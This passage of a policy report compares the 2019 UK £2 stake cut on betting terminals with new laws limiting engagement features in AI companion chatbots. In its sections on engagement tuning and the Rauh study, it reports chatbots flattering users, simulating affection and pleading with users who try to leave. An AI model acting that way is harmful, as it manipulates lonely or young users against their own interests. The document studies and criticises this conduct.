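# The 2019 cut in UK betting-machine stakes as a precedent for limiting engagement features in AI companions and chatbots

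## What the stake cut changed, and what a comparable limit on a chatbot would be

On 1 April 2019 the British government cut the maximum stake per play from £100 to £2 on fixed-odds betting terminals, a kind of gambling machine found in high-street betting shops. The machines stayed legal, and adults could still play them for as long as they liked.

Governments now face a similar choice about AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants) and other chatbots tuned to keep people talking. Instead of banning such a product, a government can limit one of its features, such as the length of a conversation or the number of reminders to return. The stake cut is a tempting precedent because it limited one feature of a product that critics called addictive. Whether it helps predict the effects of limiting chatbots depends on what the cut achieved, how chatbots affect their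 users, and how closely a conversation resembles a bet.

### How the machine works

A fixed-odds betting terminal is a touchscreen cabinet that takes cash. It offers several games, but most people who bet large sums on it played roulette. The player loads money, touches a picture of the roulette table to choose numbers or colours, and starts the spin. Software picks one of 37 pockets at random, and the terminal adds any winnings to the player's credit. The odds are "fixed" because the payouts follow from known probabilities. The result does not depend on an event such as a horse race or a football match. *Gambling*, a UK Parliament briefing from May 2015, explains that critics at first objected to the terminals for this reason, seeing them as casino games in a bookmaker's shop.

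British law calls these terminals B2 machines. Before the cut, a player could stake up to £100 and win up to £500 on one play, and each shop could have at most four terminals. The game cycle, the shortest time allowed between plays, was 20 seconds, so a player could bet £100 three times a minute, as BBC News reported in *Sports Minister Tracey Crouch resigns over 'delay' to betting crackdown*. Because a bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, the £500 prize limit meant nobody could put more than about £14 on one number, and a £100 spin had to cover many numbers or go on something like red or black.

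Return to player is the share of all money staked that a game pays back on average. The Gambling Commission's guidance for operators, *B2 gaming machines*, describes it as an average over a large number of games. The terminal must display the figure. The law sets no minimum, and the manufacturer chooses the figure. For roulette with a single zero, it follows from the layout of the wheel. A £1 bet on one number returns £36, including the original pound, one time in 37, so the average return is 36/37, or about 97.3%. The remaining 2.7%, the house edge, is the same for a bet on red, which doubles the player's money 18 times in 37.

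Gross gambling yield is what the operator keeps after paying out winnings but before costs, which equals what players lose. It is much smaller than what they stake, because players bet the same money repeatedly. The Gambling Commission's *Impact of B2 stake change* put betting shops' revenue from the terminals at £1.78 billion in 2018, over half of what the shops made. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament gives an estimate of about £1.2 billion for players' losses on B2 machines in 2016/17. The most likely reason for the gap is that only the larger figure includes the B3 games on the same terminals, which are faster slot-type games with a £2 maximum stake.

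British surveys usually classify someone as a problem gambler if they score 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. One asks whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Some surveys use another screen, based on the psychiatric manual DSM-IV. Because these screens assess the person rather than the machine, a high rate of problem gambling among a machine's players does not show whether the machine caused the problem or attracted people who already had it.

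### What a player could expect to lose

The Gambling Commission treats the intensity of play as depending on stake, speed and return to player, which combine into a simple formula.

**Expected hourly loss = stake × plays per hour × (1 − return to player)**

A 20-second cycle allows 180 spins an hour. At £100 a spin and a 2.7% house edge, the expected loss is 100 × 180 × 0.027, or £486 an hour. At £2 a spin it is £9.72.

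Few people play that fast. B2 roulette averaged 37.22 seconds a spin, according to machine suppliers' data in the *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016), published by DCMS, the ministry responsible for gambling. That is about 97 spins an hour, which roughly halves the expected loss at either stake.

| Pace of play | Expected loss per hour at £100 a spin | Expected loss per hour at £2 a spin |
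|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds a spin (fastest allowed) | £486 | £9.72 |
| 37.22 seconds a spin (observed average) | £261 | £5.22 |

The fiftyfold difference between the columns is the change in the maximum legal stake, not the saving for a typical player. Someone who already bet £2 a spin saved nothing, and someone who bet £10 at the average pace went from an expected loss of about £26 an hour to about £5 (assuming the same game, speed and playing time). The cut did not limit the number of plays or the choice of game. Slot games on the terminals typically return 90% to 94%, so a player loses 12p to 20p on average on a £2 slot play, compared with 5.4p on a £2 spin of roulette.

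Actual losses vary widely around these averages. A player who bets £100 on red 180 times in an hour wins or loses £100 on each spin. The standard deviation of the hour's result (the usual size of a departure from the average) is about £100 × √180, or £1,340, which is nearly three times the expected loss. About one such hour in three ends in profit, and about one in forty ends with a loss of more than £3,100. This fits the Gambling Commission's advice to ministers, cited by DCMS, that a person could quite possibly lose several thousand pounds in an hour on a machine that was working normally.

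At £2 a spin, the same hour has an expected loss of £9.72 and a standard deviation of about £27. Betting the £2 on a single number every time raises the standard deviation to about £157, because wins are rare but large. In roughly one such hour in 140, the player wins nothing and loses the full £360, which is the most anyone can lose in an hour of £2 roulette. Losing £1,000 takes at least 500 spins, or nearly three hours at the fastest pace, compared with ten spins and a little over three minutes at £100 a spin.

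In figures published by UK Parliament, the median betting-machine session lasted 3 minutes 54 seconds and the median loss was £5. One session in ten lost more than £60, and one in ten lasted longer than 22 minutes. DCMS reports that about 6% of sessions lost more than £100. These figures understate how much some individuals lost in a day, probably by a fair amount, because the industry records a session as one use of one machine by one anonymous player, as a study for the charity GambleAware notes. Somebody who lost £80, went to a cash machine and came back would count as two people with moderate losses.

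### From 1999 to April 2019

The first terminals appeared in betting shops in 1999. Their numbers rose steeply after October 2001, when a change in gambling tax made low-margin games such as roulette profitable. Almost no rules applied to them until September 2007, because the law did not count them as gaming machines. The Gambling Act 2005 then came into force, classing them as B2 machines and confining them to betting shops, racetracks and casinos.

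The government tried a milder restriction before it cut the stake. From April 2015, anyone who wanted to bet more than £50 a spin had to open an account or load their cash through a member of staff. DCMS found that many players stayed under £50 and played for longer.

In October 2016 the government began a review of gaming machines. It consulted the public from 31 October 2017 to 23 January 2018 on a new maximum stake between £2 and £50, and received 7,361 survey responses, according to DCMS's *Consultation on proposals for changes to Gaming Machines and Social Responsibility Measures*. In its *Advice related to gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (2018), the regulator, the Gambling Commission, recommended £2 for slot games on the terminals but £30 for roulette and other non-slot games, as Out-Law (2018), a law firm's news service, reported in March.

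Ministers went further, and on 17 May 2018 the sports minister, Tracey Crouch, told Parliament that the limit would be £2 for every B2 game. Her main reason was the very large losses in some sessions. In *Tracey Crouch's statement on the Government Response to the Consultation*, Crouch (2018) cited 170,000 roulette sessions in which a player lost more than £1,000, none of them at an average stake of £2 or less.

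Crouch gave no start date for the cut, and the timing became contentious. In the Budget at the end of October 2018, the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, said that the cut would take effect in October 2019, together with a rise in online gambling duty to make up for the lost tax. The government denied that this was a delay and suggested that it had originally planned on April 2020. Crouch disagreed and resigned on 1 November. The same day, Kentish (2018) wrote in *Tracey Crouch resigns* that betting companies had reportedly said they could be ready by April 2019. In her resignation letter, quoted by BBC News, Crouch blamed "commitments made by others to those with registered interests" and estimated that players would lose more than £1.6 billion on the machines between the announcement and the cut.

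According to Sharecast's *FOBT stake cut moved back to April after government U-turn*, more than 100 MPs then backed an amendment to force an earlier date, including Boris Johnson and David Davis from the governing party. The government gave way within two weeks of the resignation. On 14 November, Wright (2018), the culture secretary, announced that the cut would take effect in April 2019 and that the rise in online gambling duty would be brought forward with it.

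The legal change is small. *The Gaming Machine (Miscellaneous Amendments and Revocation) Regulations 2018* (2018) replace "£100" with "£2" in the definition of a B2 machine, adjust the definition of a B3 machine to keep the two categories distinct, and repeal the £50 rule of 2015, which no longer had a purpose. They contain nothing about the speed of the game, the prize limit or the number of terminals in a shop. Operators made the change through a software update, which some installed in March to test.

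The stake cut covers only Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales), although people often call it a UK measure. Gambling law is devolved in Northern Ireland, as DCMS noted at the time, and the Gambling Act 2005 does not extend there. Racing Post's *Ladbrokes to apply change in FOBT stakes in Northern Ireland* described the terminals as in a legal grey area under a 1985 order, and reported that the bookmaker Ladbrokes would adopt the £2 limit there voluntarily. Northern Ireland set its own figure only in January 2025, when *The Gaming (Variation of Monetary Limits) Order (Northern Ireland) 2025* (2025) allowed a £2 stake and a £500 prize on gaming machines in betting shops, bingo clubs and amusement arcades. On paper that was an increase, from 30p and £25. Trade press reports such as SBC News' *Northern Ireland aligns FOBTs rules as parties remain silent on gambling overhaul* (2025) took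 the order to cover fixed-odds betting terminals, although its text does not name them.

### What it means to tune a chatbot for engagement

A companion chatbot is an AI system that someone builds or uses for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Companies market some apps for this purpose, but people also use general assistants this way, so whether a chatbot counts as a companion depends partly on the user. A chatbot is engagement-tuned if its makers have trained, selected or designed it to increase how long or how often people use it.

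Training is the least visible of these routes. A developer starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation and collects a signal about its replies, such as users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The developer trains a second model to predict that signal, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher on the prediction. If the signal is ratings, the chatbot shifts towards replies that people like. One known risk is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. The same procedure can tune the chatbot for retention if the signal is whether the user sent another message or opened the app again the next day. Selection is a cruder method, in which the company gives two versions to two groups of users and keeps the version with the longer conversations. Both methods will tend to favour clingy replies if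 those replies keep people talking, even if nobody instructs the chatbot to be clingy.

Design is easier to observe. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, listed more than 130 companion apps and examined the five with the most users that met their criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed a fixed script on each app, signing up, exploring the free version and then paying. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Other team members then annotated the recordings.

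*Memory* lets an app store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. Replika adds a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Paradot displayed a message that it was creating memories, and when the user tapped to view them, it showed an offer to upgrade.

The apps used rewards and messages as *prompts to return*. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it to users who switched on notifications. The two apps without daily rewards still encouraged people to come back regularly, through unprompted notifications or messages worded as worry about their absence.

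*Simulated affection* started early. The apps generated messages that claimed a bond with the user very soon after the first contact. When the researchers typed that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps responded with sadness or with a request to justify the decision. Nomi's reply included the words "please don't go!" (These were single messages, so they show that such replies occur and not how often.)

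*Paid tiers* tie the other features to money. All five apps sold in-app currency as well as subscriptions. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screen. Linky, Paradot and Replika scored the user's "relationship" with a character in levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Linky also had slot-machine mini-games and paid random card draws, which are similar to the games on betting machines.

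Rauh and colleagues studied the apps from the outside, so they could not see which signals the companies trained their models on. Their work is good evidence of what a new user meets in the first days, but the walk-throughs were too short for them to see behaviour that only emerges after months of use.

### What a rule could cap

The stake cut was a feature limit, which is a rule that caps or bans a named property of a product rather than restricting who may use it. It applied to every player and left the game available. A comparable rule for chatbots would apply to every user and leave the chatbot available. It could limit at least five quantities. The caps in this table are illustrations.

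| Quantity | What a cap might look like | What it would leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An hour a day, or a forced break after 45 minutes | How absorbing each minute is |
| Messages | 100 replies a day | The length and content of each reply |
| Memory | Deletion of personal details after a week | The pull of the current conversation |
| Notifications | One unprompted message a day, none at night | Everything after the user opens the app |
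| Emotional expression | No claims to love or miss the user, no pleas when the user leaves | Time, messages and reminders |

The stake cut limited how much people could bet on each play, but not how often they could play. Limits on a chatbot's memory or emotional expression look more like this than time or message limits do, because they weaken each exchange without restricting the number of exchanges. The nearest gambling equivalent of a daily time limit would be a cap on the number of spins.

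As a rough counterpart to the gambling formula, daily chatbot use equals the number of visits multiplied by the minutes per visit. Notifications and daily rewards mostly raise the number of visits, while memory and affection probably affect both. If a ban on notifications cut a user's visits from ten a day to five, but each visit grew from six minutes to twelve, the total would still be an hour. The chatbot formula also has no equivalent of the house edge, which turns plays into pounds lost, so it can't be used to tell whether an hour with a chatbot does a person good or harm.

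The quantities also differ in how easily a regulator could check them. An inspector can test whether a terminal accepts a £5 stake, and could count notifications almost as easily. Emotional expression is harder to check, though perhaps not as hard as it sounds. Of the 575 features that Rauh and colleagues marked up, 171 were cases of human-like presentation, such as a character with feelings or a past, and the annotators disagreed about only five of them after comparing notes. At least 84 of the 171 were in text that the model generated, so a rule that covered only buttons and screens would miss about half. The annotators had more trouble with the design of choices, where they disagreed on 8 cases out of 100. Most of those disputes were about when an ordinary way of keeping or charging users becomes manipulative.

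## The limits that laws now place on companion chatbots

The limits that several governments have written for companion chatbots fall into four kinds. A *numerical cap* sets a maximum for something countable, such as minutes of use. A *feature ban* prohibits a behaviour or design, such as flattery. A *reminder or disclosure* requires the company to tell users something but does not otherwise change the product. An *access rule* restricts who may use the product, or which version each person gets. The £2 stake limit was a numerical cap that applied to every customer in the shop, but few of the new chatbot rules set a cap for all users.

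Most of the detailed rules come from American states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. By 1 September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. New York and California have since added much stricter laws for minors. China's national rules, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic (human-like) AI services, took effect on 15 July 2026.

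| Kind of rule | Examples | As easy to check as a £2 stake? | Are adults covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical cap | California's one-hour session and two-hour day; New York's twelve-hour limit on using personal details | Time limits, nearly; memory, less so | Only where the company has not established their age |
| Feature ban | New York's ban on flattery; state rules against points or rewards; China's ban on inducing dependence | Points and rewards, yes; flattery and dependence, no | Mostly not in the US; yes in China |
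| Reminder or disclosure | New York's notice after three hours; China's after two | Yes | Usually |
| Access rule | Age checks in New York and California; China's ban on virtual partners for minors | Whether a check exists, yes; how often it fails, no | Adults may have to prove their age |

### Numerical caps

California has the closest equivalent to a stake limit. Its SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must by default end any continuous session after one hour and limit total use to two hours a day. It must also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's use of earlier conversations. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

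An inspector could test the time limits in an afternoon with an account registered to a 15-year-old. Testing the notification rule would take even less work, since the inspector could leave a phone unused for a week and then check which notifications had arrived.

The caps are still looser than a stake limit. A parent can raise or remove them, whereas a bookmaker could not lift the £2 maximum for any customer. The daily limit covers only the chatbots that one company controls, so a child who has used up two hours on one app can start again on a rival's. The law also sets no minimum break between sessions. If a company allowed a new session after a minute, the one-hour limit would do very little, and only the daily limit would meaningfully restrict use.

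Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a survey by the charity Common Sense Media in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used AI companions at least a few times a month. Most of them probably never come near two hours in a day, so a two-hour daily cap would mainly affect the heaviest users. The stake cut similarly changed nothing for people already betting £2 a spin.

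The rule on memory is looser for older teenagers. A company may give 16- and 17-year-olds a chatbot with memory switched on if it has controls that stop the memory from weakening its safety measures. It may also let them resume a stored conversation, as long as it does not use stored conversations to build a lasting profile of them. So an inspector who found that a chatbot remembered a 17-year-old's break-up would have to check the company's controls before calling it a breach.

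New York's new law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, sets one numerical limit, also on memory. A chatbot may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The session limit can be much stricter than the twelve-hour limit, because a user who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later may have begun a new session. However, the law does not define a session, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

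This limit applies only to use, so the company may still store the information. An inspector could tell the chatbot about an argument with a parent and check the next day whether the chatbot brought it up. That would catch open use of the memory, but not a warmer tone that the model adopted because of it. The term "personal matters" is also unclear, since it surely covers a diagnosis but may not cover a favourite band. Brinsa relays a case from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The law may forbid the chatbot to use what the child said about the allergy.

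The New York and California laws contain few numbers. New York lists twelve barred features, while California lists four default settings and fourteen behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. Three of these 30 provisions specify a number of hours (one, two and twelve), and two more, on memory and push notifications, amount to a cap of zero. Neither law caps anything for adults who have proved their age.

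### Feature bans

New York's law consists mostly of feature bans. The left column below paraphrases the list in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), and the right column gives the judgement an inspector would have to make.

| Barred for minors and for users whose age is unchecked | What an inspector would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions | Whether a phrase like "I missed you" suggests a feeling |
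| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | Whether a tutor persona implies one |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them | Whether a recommendation is an opinion |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Where encouragement ends |
| Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions | Whether the user's message invited them |
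| Using personal matters from more than twelve hours ago or a previous session | What is personal, and when a session ends |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Whether a credulous child would be misled |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general specifies | Nothing until the attorney general makes rules |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Whether factual information "facilitates" harm |
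| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Usually clear from the wording |
| Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | How the company built and trained the system |
| Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | Mostly settled by an existing federal definition |

Compliance with the rule on flattery, for example, is hard to check because the law does not define the term. The Future of Privacy Forum, as cited by Brinsa, gives the example of a chatbot that expresses pride in a child for confiding in it. An inspector could read that reply as unlawful flattery or as ordinary support. California's version is narrower and covers only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context.

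Even with a perfect definition, testing a chatbot would take far more work than testing a betting terminal, because a chatbot's replies vary. One attempt to stake £5 is generally enough to show whether a terminal obeys the limit. If a chatbot flattered its user in one reply out of 1,000, an inspector would need to collect about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). If the same chatbot sent a million replies a day to New York's teenagers, it would flatter them about 1,000 times a day. New York's bans apply to behaviour "at any point" in a conversation, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it uncertain whether one isolated reply is enough for liability.

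The ban on unprompted emotional questions removes part of what makes a chatbot a companion. New York's 2025 companion law treated such questions as one of a companion chatbot's defining traits, and a year later the state classed them as unsafe for minors. Together with the bans on claiming feelings, implying a relationship and remembering what a child confided in earlier conversations, this leaves minors with a chatbot that answers questions but is hardly a companion. The UK stake cut still allowed roulette at £2 a spin, but for minors S9051B is closer to a ban on companion chatbots that leaves general assistants on sale in a plainer form.

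The provision on *engagement optimisation* is narrower than its name suggests. It applies only when outputs that optimise engagement supersede the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it does not stop a company from training a chatbot to keep people talking. It also does not define those guardrails. Read literally, it places little restriction on a company that has few of them. An inspector would need to see training signals and internal tests as well as transcripts, because a transcript alone does not show why the model produced a clingy reply.

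The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, so general assistants probably fall under it. Customer-service bots and research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything outside that purpose. Systems for a business's internal use are exempt without this condition. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), said that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

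The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Users cannot sue under it. The law does not specify whether each reply counts as a separate violation. If each does, a company could face penalties of up to $25 million for 1,000 flattering replies.

These duties begin on 1 January 2027. The bill's final section gives that date, as do ABC News, Yanes and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Only Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points to another date. It mentions a news report that gives 1 June 2027 and an approval memo on the Senate's page. Governors of New York sometimes use such memos to record a deal to amend a law after signing it, which might explain the June date. The January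 date applies unless the legislature passes an amendment.

California regulates companies' processes more than individual chatbot replies. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot and then submit to independent audits. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general can obtain a report for cause but must keep it confidential. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. This is a sensible way to police behaviour that an inspector could not test quickly, though it makes outsiders depend heavily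 on the auditors.

The other state laws are mostly milder. When Tobey and colleagues compared them, all but those of New York and Rhode Island imposed extra duties toward minors. Companies must generally take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against design that maximises engagement, for example by offering *points or rewards*. Of all the feature bans, the one on points or rewards comes closest to the stake cut in how easily an inspector could check it, because the daily in-app currency that Rauh and colleagues found in Replika, Linky and Paradot appears on the first screen a user sees each day. Connecticut goes further than most and forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if it could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A single demonstration might be enough to show capability, which makes the rule easier to enforce and much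 harder to comply with.

California nearly applied the theory of slot machines to companion chatbots. An early version of its first companion law, SB 243, would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, according to a summary by BillTrack50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) does not include that duty in its account of the enacted law.

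China's Interim Measures ban companies from inducing dependence in users, and unlike most of the American bans, this one protects adults. Compliance with it is also among the hardest to check. Dependence develops over weeks or months, so an inspector with a new account would not see it. A regulator would have to infer it from usage records or the company's design documents.

### Reminders and disclosures

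All twelve states in the comparison by Tobey and colleagues require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Rules of this kind are the easiest to check and the most likely to protect adults, but they also restrict the least. Washington's law adds a feature ban for users of all ages, which prohibits chatbots from expressly claiming to be human.

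New York's earlier law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. It requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at least once a day and again in chats that last more than three hours. Its sponsor describes the law without an age limit in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025). China's Interim Measures require a reminder to take a break at two-hour intervals.

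Both rules specify when a reminder must appear, but neither limits how long the user can continue after dismissing it. The gambling equivalent is the duty to display a terminal's return to player, not the limit on stakes. An inspector could verify compliance by keeping a conversation going and timing when the reminder appears.

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The law required companies to remind minors periodically to take a break and that the chatbot is AI, every three hours according to AI Law Wiki (2026). SB 1119 deletes the duties that applied when a company knew a user was a minor and, from 1 July 2027, replaces them with stronger ones, including usage reminders and repeated notices during long chats. Most California laws take effect in the January after signing. If the deletion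 does too, minors in the state could go six months without a required break reminder. For other users, SB 243 still requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a suicide protocol.

### Access rules

Almost every strict provision above depends on the company knowing which users are children. If a chatbot company mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the child loses all of those protections, including the time limit and the bans on flattery and simulated romance. Betting shops also have a minimum age of 18, but the £2 stake limit on B2 games applied to every customer, including a 16-year-old who got past the staff.

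New York makes the restricted version the default. A company may offer the features barred for minors only to a user who is not a known minor and whose age it has checked by a permitted method. Until the state's detailed rules are in force, the company may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be under 18. The company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. It must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep it. An adult who declines the age check gets the restricted version.

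California lets companies either establish users' ages, mainly from an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends to the app, or treat everyone as a child. Under the second option, a 40-year-old would face the one-hour session limit until the company actually knew that the user was an adult. A company can also avoid the caps by excluding under-18s, but it must then publish a description of how it checks ages. Some companies will probably do this rather than build a limited product for teenagers and pay for audits, in which case the law would lead to an age ban on their products instead of a limit on features.

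Elsewhere, companies have a weaker duty to find out users' ages. Under most of the twelve state laws, according to Tobey and colleagues, the duties towards minors apply only when a company knows, or should know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit material. China requires a separate mode for minors and bans virtual partners for them.

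An inspector can easily see whether an app has an age check. Measuring how often it fails would require a trial with many people of known ages, including some 17-year-olds who are trying to get through.

### Federal, British and European law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the state laws. Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to ABC News' report on the New York signing, and President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate it. States can still use their general consumer protection laws, which cover adults. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

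The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers adults. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The ban might apply to an extreme companion app, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm, which is much harder than trying out a £5 limit on betting-machine stakes.

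Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, as passed, covers only some chatbots, because Parliament wrote it for search engines, pornography sites and services where users see each other's posts. Its main duties concern illegal content and content that harms children. Neither the British nor the European act, as adopted, limits how long anyone may talk to a chatbot, how much it may remember or how often it may send notifications.

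## The case for limiting the product

Supporters of the £2 limit saw the betting terminal as an unsafe product. They wanted the government to make it less dangerous for everyone, rather than try to find and correct the players who came to harm. Campaigners and researchers now make a similar case about companion chatbots.

The argument has five steps. Harm falls mostly on heavy users, nobody can reliably identify them in time, and appeals to their self-control fail. A cap on the product restricts mainly these users and has little effect on light users, and a cap set as a single number is easy to enforce.

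### The case against the £100 stake

Crouch told Parliament in May 2018 that a £2 limit would "reduce the ability to suffer high session losses, our best proxy for harm". She said it would also reach the greatest proportion of problem gamblers. She relied on a proxy because the terminals' data show how much a player lost but not whether the player could afford it.

Crouch rejected higher limits because losses of more than £1,000 still occurred at stakes of £5 and £10. The arithmetic supports her decision, since at the £30 limit that the Gambling Commission had suggested for roulette, a player could lose £1,000 in 34 spins, or about 11 minutes at the fastest pace. At £10 it would take at least 33 minutes, which is far less than at £2. The £2 limit also matched the maximum stake on other high-street gaming machines, a consideration recorded in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Gaming machines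 and social responsibility measures* (2018), an official review of the government's cost estimates.

Poverty was also part of the case. Crouch said that players tended to live in poorer areas, and that unemployed people were the group most likely to bet £100 at a time. Matt Hancock, then culture secretary, called the machines "a social blight" in the UK government's *Government to cut Fixed Odds Betting Terminals maximum stake*.

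The Campaign for Fairer Gambling had pressed for this limit since 2013. Zarb-Cousin writes in *A new context means a new approach to advance the debate* that policymakers used to blame gambling harm on "somehow 'faulty' individuals", and that the campaign had to persuade them that the product mattered. The government took a more qualified view, with Crouch saying that harm also depends on the player and the setting.

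Heather Wardle, a gambling researcher, welcomed the cut in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2* (2018). She called it "the start of the journey, not the end", because online gambling still had no limits on stakes or speed.

### The parallel case for chatbots

New York's ban on certain chatbot features for minors came from State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, working with Attorney General Letitia James and the charity Common Sense Media. The charity's fact sheet for legislators, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, describes chatbots that "simulate intimacy through emotional mirroring, persistent validation, and constant availability". The charity argues that this speeds up attachment and can displace real relationships. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, quoted in the State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces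 Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, spoke of young people's friends being "sucked into addictive chatbots".

The legal scholar Gaia Bernstein makes the fullest version of the argument in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), which separates three layers of harm. First, chatbots lack guardrails, so some encourage self-harm or sexual conversations with children. Second, companies design them to create emotional dependence. Third, they may stop children from learning to handle the embarrassment and disagreement of real relationships.

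A limit modelled on the stake cut would mainly address the second of these harms, emotional dependence, but much of the political case in New York concerned the first. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like that of the teenager Adam Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). A chatbot can encourage self-harm in the first ten minutes of a conversation, so a cap on session length is the wrong way to address that danger.

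Neither the announcement of the New York bill nor the charity's fact sheet cites gambling regulation as a model. Bernstein's model is drug and medical-device regulation, with approval before sale and recalls afterwards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI companions* comes closer, giving "social media or online gambling" as examples of digital addiction. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) criticises the state bills but accepts that tokens, virtual rewards and other gambling-like features exploit children's inability to see the manipulation. Both comparisons concern addictive design rather than stake limits.

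### Where the harm falls

The Health Survey for England 2018 classed 12.7% of people who played machines in betting shops as problem gamblers, compared with 5.1% of those who played slot machines. The Gambling Commission's *National Strategic Assessment 2020* (2020) puts another 14.5% of the betting-shop players at moderate risk and 21.8% at low risk, leaving about half with no sign of a problem. Crouch used an earlier figure for Great Britain, 11.5%. She also told MPs that 176,000 problem gamblers played the terminals, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 17th May 2018* (2018). Her two figures imply roughly 1.5 million players.

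According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's summary of the ministry's case, problem gamblers accounted for a high proportion of spending on the machines. They bet at higher stakes than other players and used the £100 maximum more often. The harm was therefore concentrated among the people whom a lower maximum stake would restrict.

None of this proves that the terminals turned anyone into a problem gambler. An academic who had argued for the cut called the question of whether they did "a gigantic red herring" in The Conversation, and for money losses this is mostly right. Losing a month's rent in an evening hurts a person whether or not the machine created the urge to gamble, so a stake limit can reduce harm even if it prevents no addiction.

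The question of cause matters much more for chatbots than for betting machines, because an evening of conversation is not a loss in itself. If people talk to a chatbot for hours because they are lonely, a cap helps them only if the talking makes them worse off or crowds out something better. The evidence on this is still thin. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little support for general causal links between design features and emotional harm. It did find that chatbot use is correlated with such harm, and that scholars increasingly agree that designing chatbots to maximize engagement is a policy concern.

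### Finding heavy users, or asking them to stop

Betting-shop staff had little chance to step in before a serious loss because players were anonymous, paid in cash and could lose £1,000 within minutes. The Gambling Commission wanted machines to track play and warned in 2018 that a stake cut alone "doesn't go far enough".

A lower stake gives staff more time to notice. After the cut, the Gambling Commission looked at sessions on B3 games, which already had a £2 limit. Of those that lost more than £1,000, 96% lasted over an hour. The share was 69% for losses above £500 and 33% for losses above £200. (Losses of £1,000 were evidently still possible at £2 a play, on these faster games.)

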